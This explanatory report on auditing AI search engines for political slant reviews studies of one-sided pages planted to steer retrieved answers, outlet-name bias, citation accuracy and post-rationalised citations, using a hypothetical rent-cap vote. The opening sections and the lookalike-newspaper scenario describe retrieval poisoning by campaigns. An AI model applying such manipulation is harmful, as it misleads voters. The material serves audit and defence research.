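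The percentages understate how much one-sided text the model received. At the highest dose, an average of 1.74 of the five retrieved documents (35%) were additions in favour. For additions against, the average was 1.42 (28%). A campaign that supplies a fifth of the pages on a topic could therefore supply about a third of the documents the model receives, if its pages match the question well enough to rank highly.

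Four other models moved in the same directions at the highest dose:

| Model | Additions in favour | Additions against |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 |

Gemma's small negative score might mean that the arguments against had little effect on it, or that it started from a more favourable position. We can't tell which, because the researchers published a score without additions only for Claude.

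The main limitation is that the prompt required the models to answer using only the five retrieved documents, to base every claim on them, and not to refuse or call the evidence insufficient. A model that follows these instructions can use little of what it learned in training. Commercial AI search engines often add such knowledge, so the same pages may affect them less. A model also wrote the additions, which were all 45 to 82 words long, whereas real campaign pages vary much more.

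### When the model already has an opinion

Results were more mixed in an experiment that let the models use their own opinions. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3. It used human-written arguments on 107 controversial issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The models chose between two positions on each issue under four conditions: no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for both sides.

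When given no arguments, the models chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Adding arguments still changed every model's answers on many issues. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues when given no arguments. It always supported removal when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against.

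A single page can greatly change a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. With one argument in favour added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. The steady increase that Yang and colleagues measured is an average over 210 questions, and the answer to any one of them may flip suddenly. Triedman and Shmatikov's test makes flips more likely because it forces even a nearly undecided model to pick a side.

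Some arguments had no effect, and a few moved the model in the opposite direction. After reading only arguments against a TikTok ban, Llama 3.1 8B supported the ban 12 points more often than before. An auditor who assumes that every page moves the answer towards the side it argues for could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between answers written with and without retrieved pages. Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of the neutral prompts about gun control when it had no arguments to read, but it stopped refusing once it had some, even if they were balanced. Turning search on for such a model changes whether it answers. The few answers it gives without search may be unrepresentative, so a difference in stance could come from which prompts it refused.

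### Lean in the retrieval model

Between the collection of pages and the language model there is another component that can lean. Many search systems use an embedder, a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that the system can find pages similar in meaning to the question. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, trained embedders with different political leanings and connected 20 of them to each of six language models from 2024. They describe the result with a simple equation:

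*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*

*R* is the lean of the whole system, *E* is the lean of the pages that the embedder ranks first, and *L* is the lean of the language model without any pages. All three run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The sensitivity *s* measures how much of a change in the pages' lean carries over to the answer, and *ε* covers other influences, such as irrelevant pages.

The untrained embedder returned pages with an average lean of −0.43. The table's last column shows the page lean at which the whole system would have been neutral.

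| Language model | Lean without pages | Lean with a retrieved page | Page lean needed for a neutral system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The first three models became less liberal when they read liberal pages, because the pages were less liberal than the models. An auditor who saw only the citations and answers would find that both leaned left and might conclude that the pages had caused the slant, when they had reduced it.

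Sensitivity varied a good deal among the models. Llama 405B's lean almost matched that of the pages it was given, while Gemma's hardly changed. The models were generally less sensitive to political lean than to gender, which Kim and colleagues tested by asking for the names of famous people. A model's own lean did not predict its sensitivity, since Mistral leaned strongly left but was affected by the pages more than Gemma was. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with a strong lean will be unaffected by its sources, and has to measure each model separately.

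The lean of the whole collection of pages had a similar effect. As the researchers raised the share of conservative documents, the system's answers generally became more conservative at a steady rate, except with one embedder that had been retrained so heavily that it no longer worked normally. The system retrieved only one page per question and chose between two ready-made statements, so the trend may be less regular in an engine that reads 20 pages and writes its own answer.

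### Outlet names

A page's influence may depend on its publisher as well as its content. Hiding publishers' names barely changed the models' rankings in Chen and Koudas's product experiment, but it seems to have a larger effect with political news.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They showed both to a model with a neutral question, told it to cite only one, and repeated the test with the order reversed. The preference index they used is

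*CPI* = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations).

All five models preferred the left-leaning outlets. Qwen2.5-14B had the highest index, 10.64, which means that 55.3% of its citations went to the left-leaning outlets and 44.7% to the right-leaning ones. That ratio, about 1.24 to 1, is far smaller than the 20-to-1 and 48-to-1 ratios that Yang found in AI Search Arena. If commercial models have a similar preference, most of the imbalance Yang found must come from earlier steps, such as choosing which pages to retrieve.

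The researchers then removed the outlets' names. In a third version, they swapped the names, so that a Fox Business article appeared under CNN's name and vice versa.

| Model | Index with real names | Names removed | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 |

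Removing the names reduced the preference in every model, and swapping them reversed it in four of the five. The text of the articles hadn't changed, so the names must have caused part of the preference.

The paper's title overstates the result for GPT-4o, however. A left-leaning article's text and name push the model in the same direction when the names are real, and in opposite directions when they are swapped. If the two effects add up, the effect of the name is half the difference between the two index values, and the effect of the text is half their sum. For GPT-4o, that gives about 3.2 for the name and 5.9 for the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives 5.7 for the name and 1.0 for the text, which fits the title much better.

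The wording of the question had a larger effect than either. With the real names shown, GPT-4o's index was 24.4 for questions based on the left-leaning article and −6.7 for questions based on the right-leaning one. If the wording varies along with the outlets in an audit, the auditor could easily attribute this difference to the outlets.

GPT-4o correctly identified an outlet's political side from its name in 99.8% of cases, but from the text of an article in only 64%. A partisan site with an unfamiliar, neutral-sounding name might therefore escape any penalty the model applies to known partisan outlets. Names had little effect on conventional retrieval systems, whose index stayed between about −3 and +3 in all three versions. In these tests, then, the preference arose when the language model chose what to cite.

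These results come from 2024 models that read just two articles at a time. Dai and colleagues measured which article a model cited but did not measure which way its answer leaned. A model might cite CNN for the number of jobs created in December and write exactly the same sentence it would have written if it had cited Fox Business.

#### Names and the reading of an article

An outlet's name can also change how a model interprets a text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models to classify articles as left, centre or right, attributing each article in turn to nine outlets, including the Guardian, the BBC and Breitbart. The models' classifications moved towards the named outlet's reputation. GPT-4.1's moved less than the others', but in a consistent direction. Classifications were easiest to shift for articles without a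 strong slant, perhaps because the text gave the model less evidence to judge by.

Park and Kim also made up outlets, such as the *Millennial Times*, and the open models they tested still tended to shift their judgements in the direction the name suggested. So a campaign might influence how a model reads its site just by choosing its name. The outlet's name also changed the sentiment of the models' summaries, but only subtly. Writing summaries is closer to what an AI search engine does than sorting articles by politics.

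The author's nationality can have a similar effect. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes a University of Zurich study by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, in which four models made 192,000 assessments of short texts on 24 controversial topics. When the prompt named no source, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement fell sharply when the researchers attributed the texts to particular people or models. The most extreme case involved geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, where the Chinese model DeepSeek agreed with a text up to 75% less when the prompt identified the author as Chinese. The models rated finished texts, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a search answer.

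#### Designing a name test

An auditor who hides an outlet's name should also hide other details that could identify it. The prompts in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) identify outlets by their web address, social media handle, number of followers or year of founding. If an auditor removes only the name, the model can probably still recognise the outlet from its web address.

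Real articles also differ in quality, so it is hard to tell whether a model chose an article for its outlet or its quality. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models equally plausible but conflicting facts from different sources. For Measure 7, the auditor could attribute a $4 million estimate of enforcement costs to one outlet and a $3 million estimate to another, then swap the outlets. If the model repeats the same outlet's figure both times, its choice depends on the source.

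The same approach works for reliability ratings. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test that swaps the labels "high" and "low" and leaves every text and source name unchanged. A company that licenses ratings of news outlets for its search engine could use this test to check whether a label can outweigh the evidence on the page.

### Replacing the pages about Measure 7

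Suppose a second AI search engine answers the Harlow Bay resident's neutral question, "What will happen if Measure 7 passes?" It retrieves five pages, three of them from groups that support the rent cap, and its answers usually favour the measure. The auditor wants to know whether those three pages cause the slant.

Consumer products don't normally let users choose the retrieved pages, so the auditor sends the question and the saved pages to the same model through its API. In half of the runs, the auditor replaces the supporters' pages with three from opponents. The replacements have the same positions in the list, similar lengths and a similar amount of evidence, since a longer or better-argued page might change the answer for reasons unrelated to its politics. Someone then codes each answer without knowing which pages the model read.

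| Pages | Runs | Answers that favour the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Replacements | 40 | 14 (35%) |

The difference is 30 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of runs. With 0.65, 0.35 and 40 runs each, the margin is about 21 points, so the interval runs from about 9 to 51. Zero lies outside it, which is good evidence that the choice of pages affected the answer. The size of the effect is much less certain. To reduce the margin to ten points, the auditor would need about 175 runs with each set of pages.

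The remaining 14 favourable answers may come from the sources rather than the model's training, because the replacement set still contained two of the original pages, and opponents' pages may mention arguments for the cap. Extra runs without any pages would show how the model answers on its own, unless it refuses.

The auditor should also replace the three supporters' pages with three others from supporters. Any change to the pages, even shuffling them, can alter an answer, as Chen and colleagues found. If the new supporters' pages produce 25 favourable answers out of 40, the fall to 14 probably came from the side the pages take. If they also produce about 14, the original three pages may just have been unusually persuasive.

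For the lookalike newspaper, the auditor can use a different test, keeping the text of the two *Harlow Bay Ledger* stories unchanged but attributing them to the *Ledger* in some runs and to the campaign against Measure 7 in others. If the model repeats the $4 million enforcement cost as a fact only when the stories are attributed to the *Ledger*, then presenting them as newspaper stories has changed the answer.

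All these runs use one question about one ballot measure, so a general claim about the engine would require repeating the replacement for many measures. Even then, the result would show only how a model answers from pages that someone else chose. The commercial engine might retrieve different pages, or search again after reading the first set.

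## Checking whether each citation supports its claim

Replacing the pages shows how they affect an answer, but a Harlow Bay resident sees only the finished text and its links. Those links are useful only if the cited pages contain the answer's claims.

### Splitting the answer and judging each link

The auditor first splits the answer into single claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which defined the usual measures of citation quality, checked whole sentences but acknowledged that a sentence can contain several claims. "Builders would cancel projects and owners of small buildings would sell" contains two, and a page may support only one of them. Phrases such as "the tenants' union expects" should stay in the claim, because a page can show that a group expects something without showing that it will happen.

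The auditor next pairs each claim with its links. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that Perplexity and OpenAI's search product return citations as separate data through their APIs, while Gemini's have to be extracted from the text. A link at the end of a paragraph may be meant to support only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. The auditor should choose one rule for these links in advance and apply it to every engine.

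Someone then reads each cited page and records one of four verdicts:

- **Full support:** the page backs everything in the claim.
- **Partial support:** the page backs some of the claim but not all of it.
- **No support:** the page doesn't back any of the claim.
- **Contradiction:** the page says the opposite.

Liu and colleagues had no separate category for citations that contradict the claim. A political audit should have one, because an answer that reverses a study's finding misleads readers more than one that links to an irrelevant page.

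A page supports a claim if the claim would be accurate with "According to this page" in front of it. This test doesn't show whether the claim is true. The $4 million enforcement cost passes the test because the *Harlow Bay Ledger* gives that figure, even though the campaign against Measure 7 runs the site.

#### Missing, locked and altered pages

| Problem | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The link leads to an error page | Looks for the page in web archives and on the publisher's site, then records it as "dead" if it once existed or "no trace found" if it may never have |
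| The page is behind a paywall | Gets access through a subscription or library, or records "could not check" |
| The page has changed | Judges the copy saved on the day of the answer |
| The link leads to a copy on another site | Judges the copy and records the original publisher |

Leaving unreadable pages out of the results can introduce a political slant. If newspapers charge readers and campaign sites are free, most of the omitted claims will come from newspapers. Reporting a range is safer. If cited pages fully support 500 of 1,000 claims and fail to support 350, and the auditor can't check the other 150, the true share of fully supported claims is between 50% and 65%.

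Some claims need several pages to support them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Each page supports part of the sentence, and together they support all of it. The pages together must support the claim without the model adding a judgement of its own. The last claim in the Measure 7 answer, that "on balance" the city would have fewer homes to rent, would fail this test even if it linked to both *Ledger* stories, because neither story compares the losses with anything else.

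### Citation recall and precision

Recall is the share of claims fully supported by their cited pages, and precision is the share of citations that support their claim. A citation that only partly supports its claim counts towards precision if the cited pages fully support the claim together but none does so alone.

| | Claim in the Measure 7 answer | Fully supported | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
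| 1 | 3% cap | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Exemption for newer buildings | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | Builders expect to cancel projects | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | Owners of small buildings would sell | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 5 | $4 million enforcement cost | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 6 | 6% fall in rental homes elsewhere | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 7 | Supporters say a renter would save $600 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 8 | Rents in uncapped buildings would rise | No | 0 of 1 |
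| 9 | Most residents oppose the measure | Partly | 0 of 2 |
| 10 | Fewer homes to rent on balance | No | No links |
| | **Total** | **7 of 10 (70%)** | **9 of 12 (75%)** |

Claim 8 fails because the university study has no data on rents in uncapped buildings. Claim 9 cites the wire report, which mentions no polling, and the *Ledger*, which reports a poll that the campaign paid for. The answer states the poll's result as a fact about residents, so the *Ledger* only partly supports the claim. With only ten claims, one debatable verdict makes a large difference to the scores. An auditor who accepted the poll as full support would get a recall of 80% and a precision of 83%.

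If the engine had put no links on claims 8 and 9, its precision would have risen to 100%, but its recall would have stayed at 70%. Publishing precision alone would therefore reward an engine for leaving its weakest claims uncited.

Neither figure shows which side the errors favour. All three failed claims are against the rent cap, and the only claim for it passes. An auditor can check for this pattern by calculating recall separately for each side's claims, but this requires many answers.

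### Correcting an automated judge

Human checking is slow. In Liu and colleagues' study, people took about four minutes to assess each answer that had citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model, GPT-5 by default, for about 80,000 checks of whether a page supported a statement.

A judge that accepts too many claims makes an engine look better than it is. Let *a* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts, and *m* the share of all claims that it accepts. The true share of supported claims, *t*, is then

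*t* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If the judge accepts 60% of the claims in an audit, the share actually supported is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46%. Of every 1,000 claims, the judge accepts about 438 correctly and 162 wrongly. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct the results of imperfect medical tests.

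#### How many human labels this takes

To find *a* and *b*, people have to label some of the claims themselves. Suppose the judge has checked 2,000 claims and the auditor wants to know the true share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. With this judge, there are three ways to do it:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate *a* and *b* from a separate random sample, then use the formula | About 870 |
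| Ignore the judge and estimate the share from human labels alone | About 380 |
| Label a random sample of the judged claims and correct the accepted and rejected groups separately | About 235 |

The first method needs more labels than working without a judge, because dividing by the difference between *a* and *b* magnifies any errors in them. It is useful mainly when the judge's error rates are already known from similar claims. Otherwise the third method is better. In this example, people would find that about 73% of the accepted claims and 6% of the rejected ones are supported. Weighting these by the shares of claims the judge accepted and rejected gives 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.06, which is again about 46%.

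These numbers assume independent claims. Claims in one answer often fail together, so a real audit needs more labels, ideally from many different answers.

The judge's error rates may also differ between the two political sides. Suppose 46% of the claims on each side are supported, but the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the unsupported claims for the rent cap and only 20% of those against it. It would report 60% support for claims favoring the cap and 55% for claims opposing it, and the auditor would find a difference that the engine didn't produce. People should label enough claims from each side to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

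Errors of this size are realistic. In a check of 100 cases, the *DeepTRACE* judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the invented judge above would have a correlation of about 0.66. But a correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so it can't be used to correct the *DeepTRACE* results.

### How often citations fail

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and 34 people checked the answers. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

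| Engine, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat accounts for much of the low average recall, and the other three engines average 65%. Yet people rated YouChat's answers the most helpful and Bing Chat's the least. Four engines are too few to prove a general rule, but the result suggests that readers can't judge citations by how useful an answer seems. Bing Chat's precision may be high because it copied from its sources. When asked what guides the evolution of society, it closely followed sources on biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant.

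Precision was lower for debate topics (70.3%) than for the average question. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because each of these products now runs on a different model or has shut down.

#### Deep research and ordinary search in 2025

*DeepTRACE* is the most detailed of the newer audits. Venkit and colleagues gave 303 questions to nine systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. The debate website ProCon supplied 168 of the questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied 135. The audit included several "deep research" modes, which read many pages and write a long report.

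| System | Citation precision | Relevant statements that no listed page supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The last column is a looser measure than citation recall, because a statement passes if any page in the answer's source list supports it, even if the answer cites that page for something else. GPT-5's two modes differ from each other more than most rival companies' products do, so an audit has to name the mode as well as the model. A voter with a quick question probably uses the faster search mode, which had the lowest precision in the table.

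Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Copilot's average report had about 37 statements and 11 citations, of which about seven were accurate. The judge marked only about five of the statements as relevant to the question, and fewer than one of those as supported. Most of the accurate citations must then belong to statements the judge marked as irrelevant, which suggests it applied the relevance test too strictly. The paper also gives Gemini's precision as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

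The researchers excluded about 15% of the cited pages because they couldn't extract the text, usually due to a paywall or a missing page. A statement that relied on one of these pages would probably have counted as unsupported. The very high rates of unsupported statements for Copilot and Perplexity are therefore less certain than the finding that GPT-5 cited much more accurately in deep research mode than in ordinary search.

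#### News answers judged by journalists

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer news questions. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025.

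The EBU reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. These are shares of answers, so they can't be compared with recall or precision. An answer with nine good citations and one bad one could count as a failure. The sourcing category also includes answers that gave no sources.

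One of Gemini's answers combined several errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini answered that he allegedly had, and attributed this to a Radio France segment. The segment was satire, and the link led to a video by the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Gemini also relied on a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed its claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article.

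The wording of the questions may have increased the error rate. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which could push a model to name that broadcaster even if it had found nothing suitable there. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

For the BBC alone, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The second round used the free versions of the assistants, apparently a change from the first, so the drop can't be attributed to better technology alone.

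#### Wrong articles and broken links

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested a simpler skill in February 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

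The 60% figure measures how often the tools failed to identify an article from a passage, although people often quote it as the share of AI citations that are wrong. Few voters ask AI tools to identify articles, but the findings about links apply more widely. Grok 3 cited a page that led to an error message in 154 of its 200 answers, and it sometimes invented an address for an article it had identified correctly. Some tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL, so an auditor who rates sources by web address would attribute those articles to the wrong outlet.

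Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai found similar errors when they studied Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, according to Yang. Copilot often misattributed or wrongly summarised professional news reports, and many of its links were broken.

#### Systems in use in 2026

No published audit seems to have measured claim-by-claim support in the commercial AI search engines in use in late 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting its October 2025 figures in July 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that tested accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for AI-written sources but didn't check whether the sources supported the answers.

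The newest claim-level figures for commercial products are therefore the *DeepTRACE* results from August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and their citations may have too. Anyone who wants the current rate for political questions will have to measure it.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A page can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then links to a page that happens to mention it. The link is correct, but it misrepresents where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing answers with the help of retrieved pages.) The paper defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the claim, and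 the page influenced what the model wrote. Systems that write the answer first and look for links afterwards can't meet the last condition.

If a model writes slanted claims from memory and then finds pages to match, an auditor who counts its citations will wrongly conclude that the model inherited the slant from those pages. Giving the model better pages may then change its citations without changing its claims.

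#### Removing or altering a page

An auditor can test a citation by removing the cited page and having the model answer again. For the exemption in claim 2, the auditor would send the model the same question and saved pages without the wire report, perhaps 20 times. If the exemption disappears from the answers, the model probably depended on the report. If it remains, the model may have taken it from another page or from its training data, since rent caps often exempt newer buildings.

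The auditor has to remove every page that contains the claim, including pages the engine read but didn't cite. This may be impossible in a commercial product, because the displayed citations are not a complete record of what the engine retrieved, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns. For claim 6, both the university study and the *Ledger* story give the 6% figure, so removing only one would show little.

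Removing a page has another weakness, which also affected the Japanese election study. A model that can write a claim without the page may still have used the page when it was there. Altering the page is a better test. If the auditor changes the exemption in the saved wire report from 15 years to 20, a model that takes the number from the report should write 20.

#### How common post-rationalisation is

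Wallat and colleagues proposed altering the cited page but instead tested adding text to other pages. They gave Command R+, a model built to write cited answers, factual questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then added a few words from the model's answer to a passage that had not been their source, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases where the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% where the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% where it was a random passage.

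*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control and found much lower rates. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

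| Questions and passages | Claims for which the citation followed the added words |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% |

The control shows that one version of the original test is misleading. When Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited those passages in 79–90% of cases, compared with 100% without the added words. The high rate therefore came from the choice of passages, and Wallat and colleagues' 55% has the same flaw.

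Their 57% figure is harder to dismiss because the model had not cited those passages before. They counted only the answers that repeated the original statement, roughly two-thirds of the total, which explains only part of the gap. The two studies also used different models and different rules for matching a citation to a claim.

Even the lower rates may overstate the problem. Once the researchers add the words to a passage, it does contain them, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The low rate for web text is perhaps the most relevant to AI search, but the answers in that dataset were also longer, and the study can't separate the effect of web text from that of answer length.

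Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents built from the same Qwen model and rewarded in training mainly for correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. But the researchers gave the agents fixed passages, and the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

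These results come from small open models and one older commercial model, all answering factual questions. They show that post-rationalisation happens, but not how often it happens when ChatGPT or Gemini answers a question about an election. An auditor in Harlow Bay could find out for one claim by repeating the test with the altered wire report 20 times. Suppose 14 answers give the new figure of 20 years, and six still say 15 and link to the report. In those six, the model didn't take the number from the page it cited, but all six would have passed a support check if the report hadn't been altered.

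## Finding slant in answers whose citations are accurate

The first Measure 7 answer contained three claims that its links didn't fully support. Suppose the developer fixes this, and a resident asks the same question a week later. By then the campaign against the measure has opened a second site, *Harbour Business Weekly*, with a page that reprints the *Ledger*'s story on landlords and adds three predictions. The engine retrieves this page and the original five, then writes a new answer.

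| | Claim in the new answer | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure 7 would cap yearly rent increases at 3%. | Wire report |
| 2 | Buildings less than 15 years old would be exempt. | Wire report |
| 3 | Builders expect to cancel projects. | *Ledger* on builders |
| 4 | Rental homes fell by 6% in another city after a similar cap. | *Ledger* on builders |
| 5 | In a recent poll, most residents opposed the measure. | *Ledger* on builders |
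| 6 | Owners of small buildings would sell. | *Ledger* on landlords; *Weekly* |
| 7 | Enforcement would cost the city $4 million a year. | *Ledger* on landlords; *Weekly* |
| 8 | Landlords would put off repairs. | *Weekly* |
| 9 | Banks would lend less for new buildings. | *Weekly* |
| 10 | The city's income from property tax would fall. | *Weekly* |

All 12 citations support their claims, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. But eight of the ten claims come from the campaign's pages. A resident who checked every link would find no error but wouldn't learn that the tenants' union expects fewer evictions, that supporters promise renters $600 a year in savings, or that tenants in the other city became more likely to stay in their homes. The engine had retrieved pages containing all three points.

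Real answers can mislead in the same way. In the EBU study, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source contained both numbers, but the scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events. A reader would infer that climate change had intensified about 11% of the events, when the share among those investigated was 86%.

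### Why faithfulness scores miss the problem

Developers often test these systems with automatic faithfulness scores, such as the one in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model splits the answer into statements and labels each one by comparing it with the retrieved pages. The score is then

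*F* = supported statements / all statements.

The new Measure 7 answer scores 10/10, or 1. If it also included the three missing points, it would score 13/13, which is also 1. RAGAS can't detect the omission because its faithfulness score is what *MTRAG* (2025) calls "reference-less", meaning that it doesn't compare the answer with a model answer. Yang and colleagues likewise criticize RAGAS because an answer can score well by faithfully restating one-sided pages.

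A useful warning can even lower the score. None of the six pages includes the fact that the campaign runs the *Ledger*. If the engine added this fact from elsewhere, the pages would support only 10 of 11 statements, and the score would fall to 0.91.

Some tools define faithfulness even more loosely. DeepEval counts a claim as faithful if it doesn't contradict the pages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written without any pages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict, while answers written with pages scored only 0.893–0.902.

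Scores that compare a summary with the original text have a similar weakness. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) illustrated it with three people discussing whether an office should buy doughnuts. They scored four summaries of the discussion with BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. They then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and scored each speaker's portion separately.

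| Summary | Whole text | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two speakers' positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The accurate paraphrase scores worse than the two faulty summaries when the whole text is scored at once. It scores better than them when each speaker is scored separately, but only by about 0.05, so an auditor shouldn't judge a single answer by this score alone.

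### Omission

To check for omissions, the auditor lists the main facts and arguments from all the retrieved pages, marks which side each one helps, and records which ones appear in the answer.

| Points in the six pages | In the pages | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (the terms of the measure) | 2 | 2 |
| Against the cap | 8 | 8 |
| For the cap | 3 | 0 |

The auditor should report coverage for each side, because the overall figure of 10 of 13, or 77%, looks respectable despite the imbalance. The table also helps locate the fault. Here the engine retrieved the supporters' points, but the model left them out. If the retrieved pages had contained no points for the cap, the fault would have been in retrieval or in the pages available to retrieve. To detect that, the auditor needs a list of arguments from outside the retrieved pages, such as an official voter guide that prints both campaigns'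 arguments.

*MODS* (2025) uses a quicker measure for debatable questions: how many of the source documents an answer cites, and how evenly it cites them. The new answer cites four of the six pages. But citing the party's page for the 3% cap would raise the count to five without adding an argument, so counting arguments is safer than counting pages.

Omissions are common. The EBU's journalists found significant problems with missing context in 14% of answers. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and mentioned only one of the views. *ARC* (2025) measured how many key arguments from legal opinions and other long documents were included in summaries, and found that every model left some out. Its analysis suggests that omitting important content is a bigger problem than getting it wrong.

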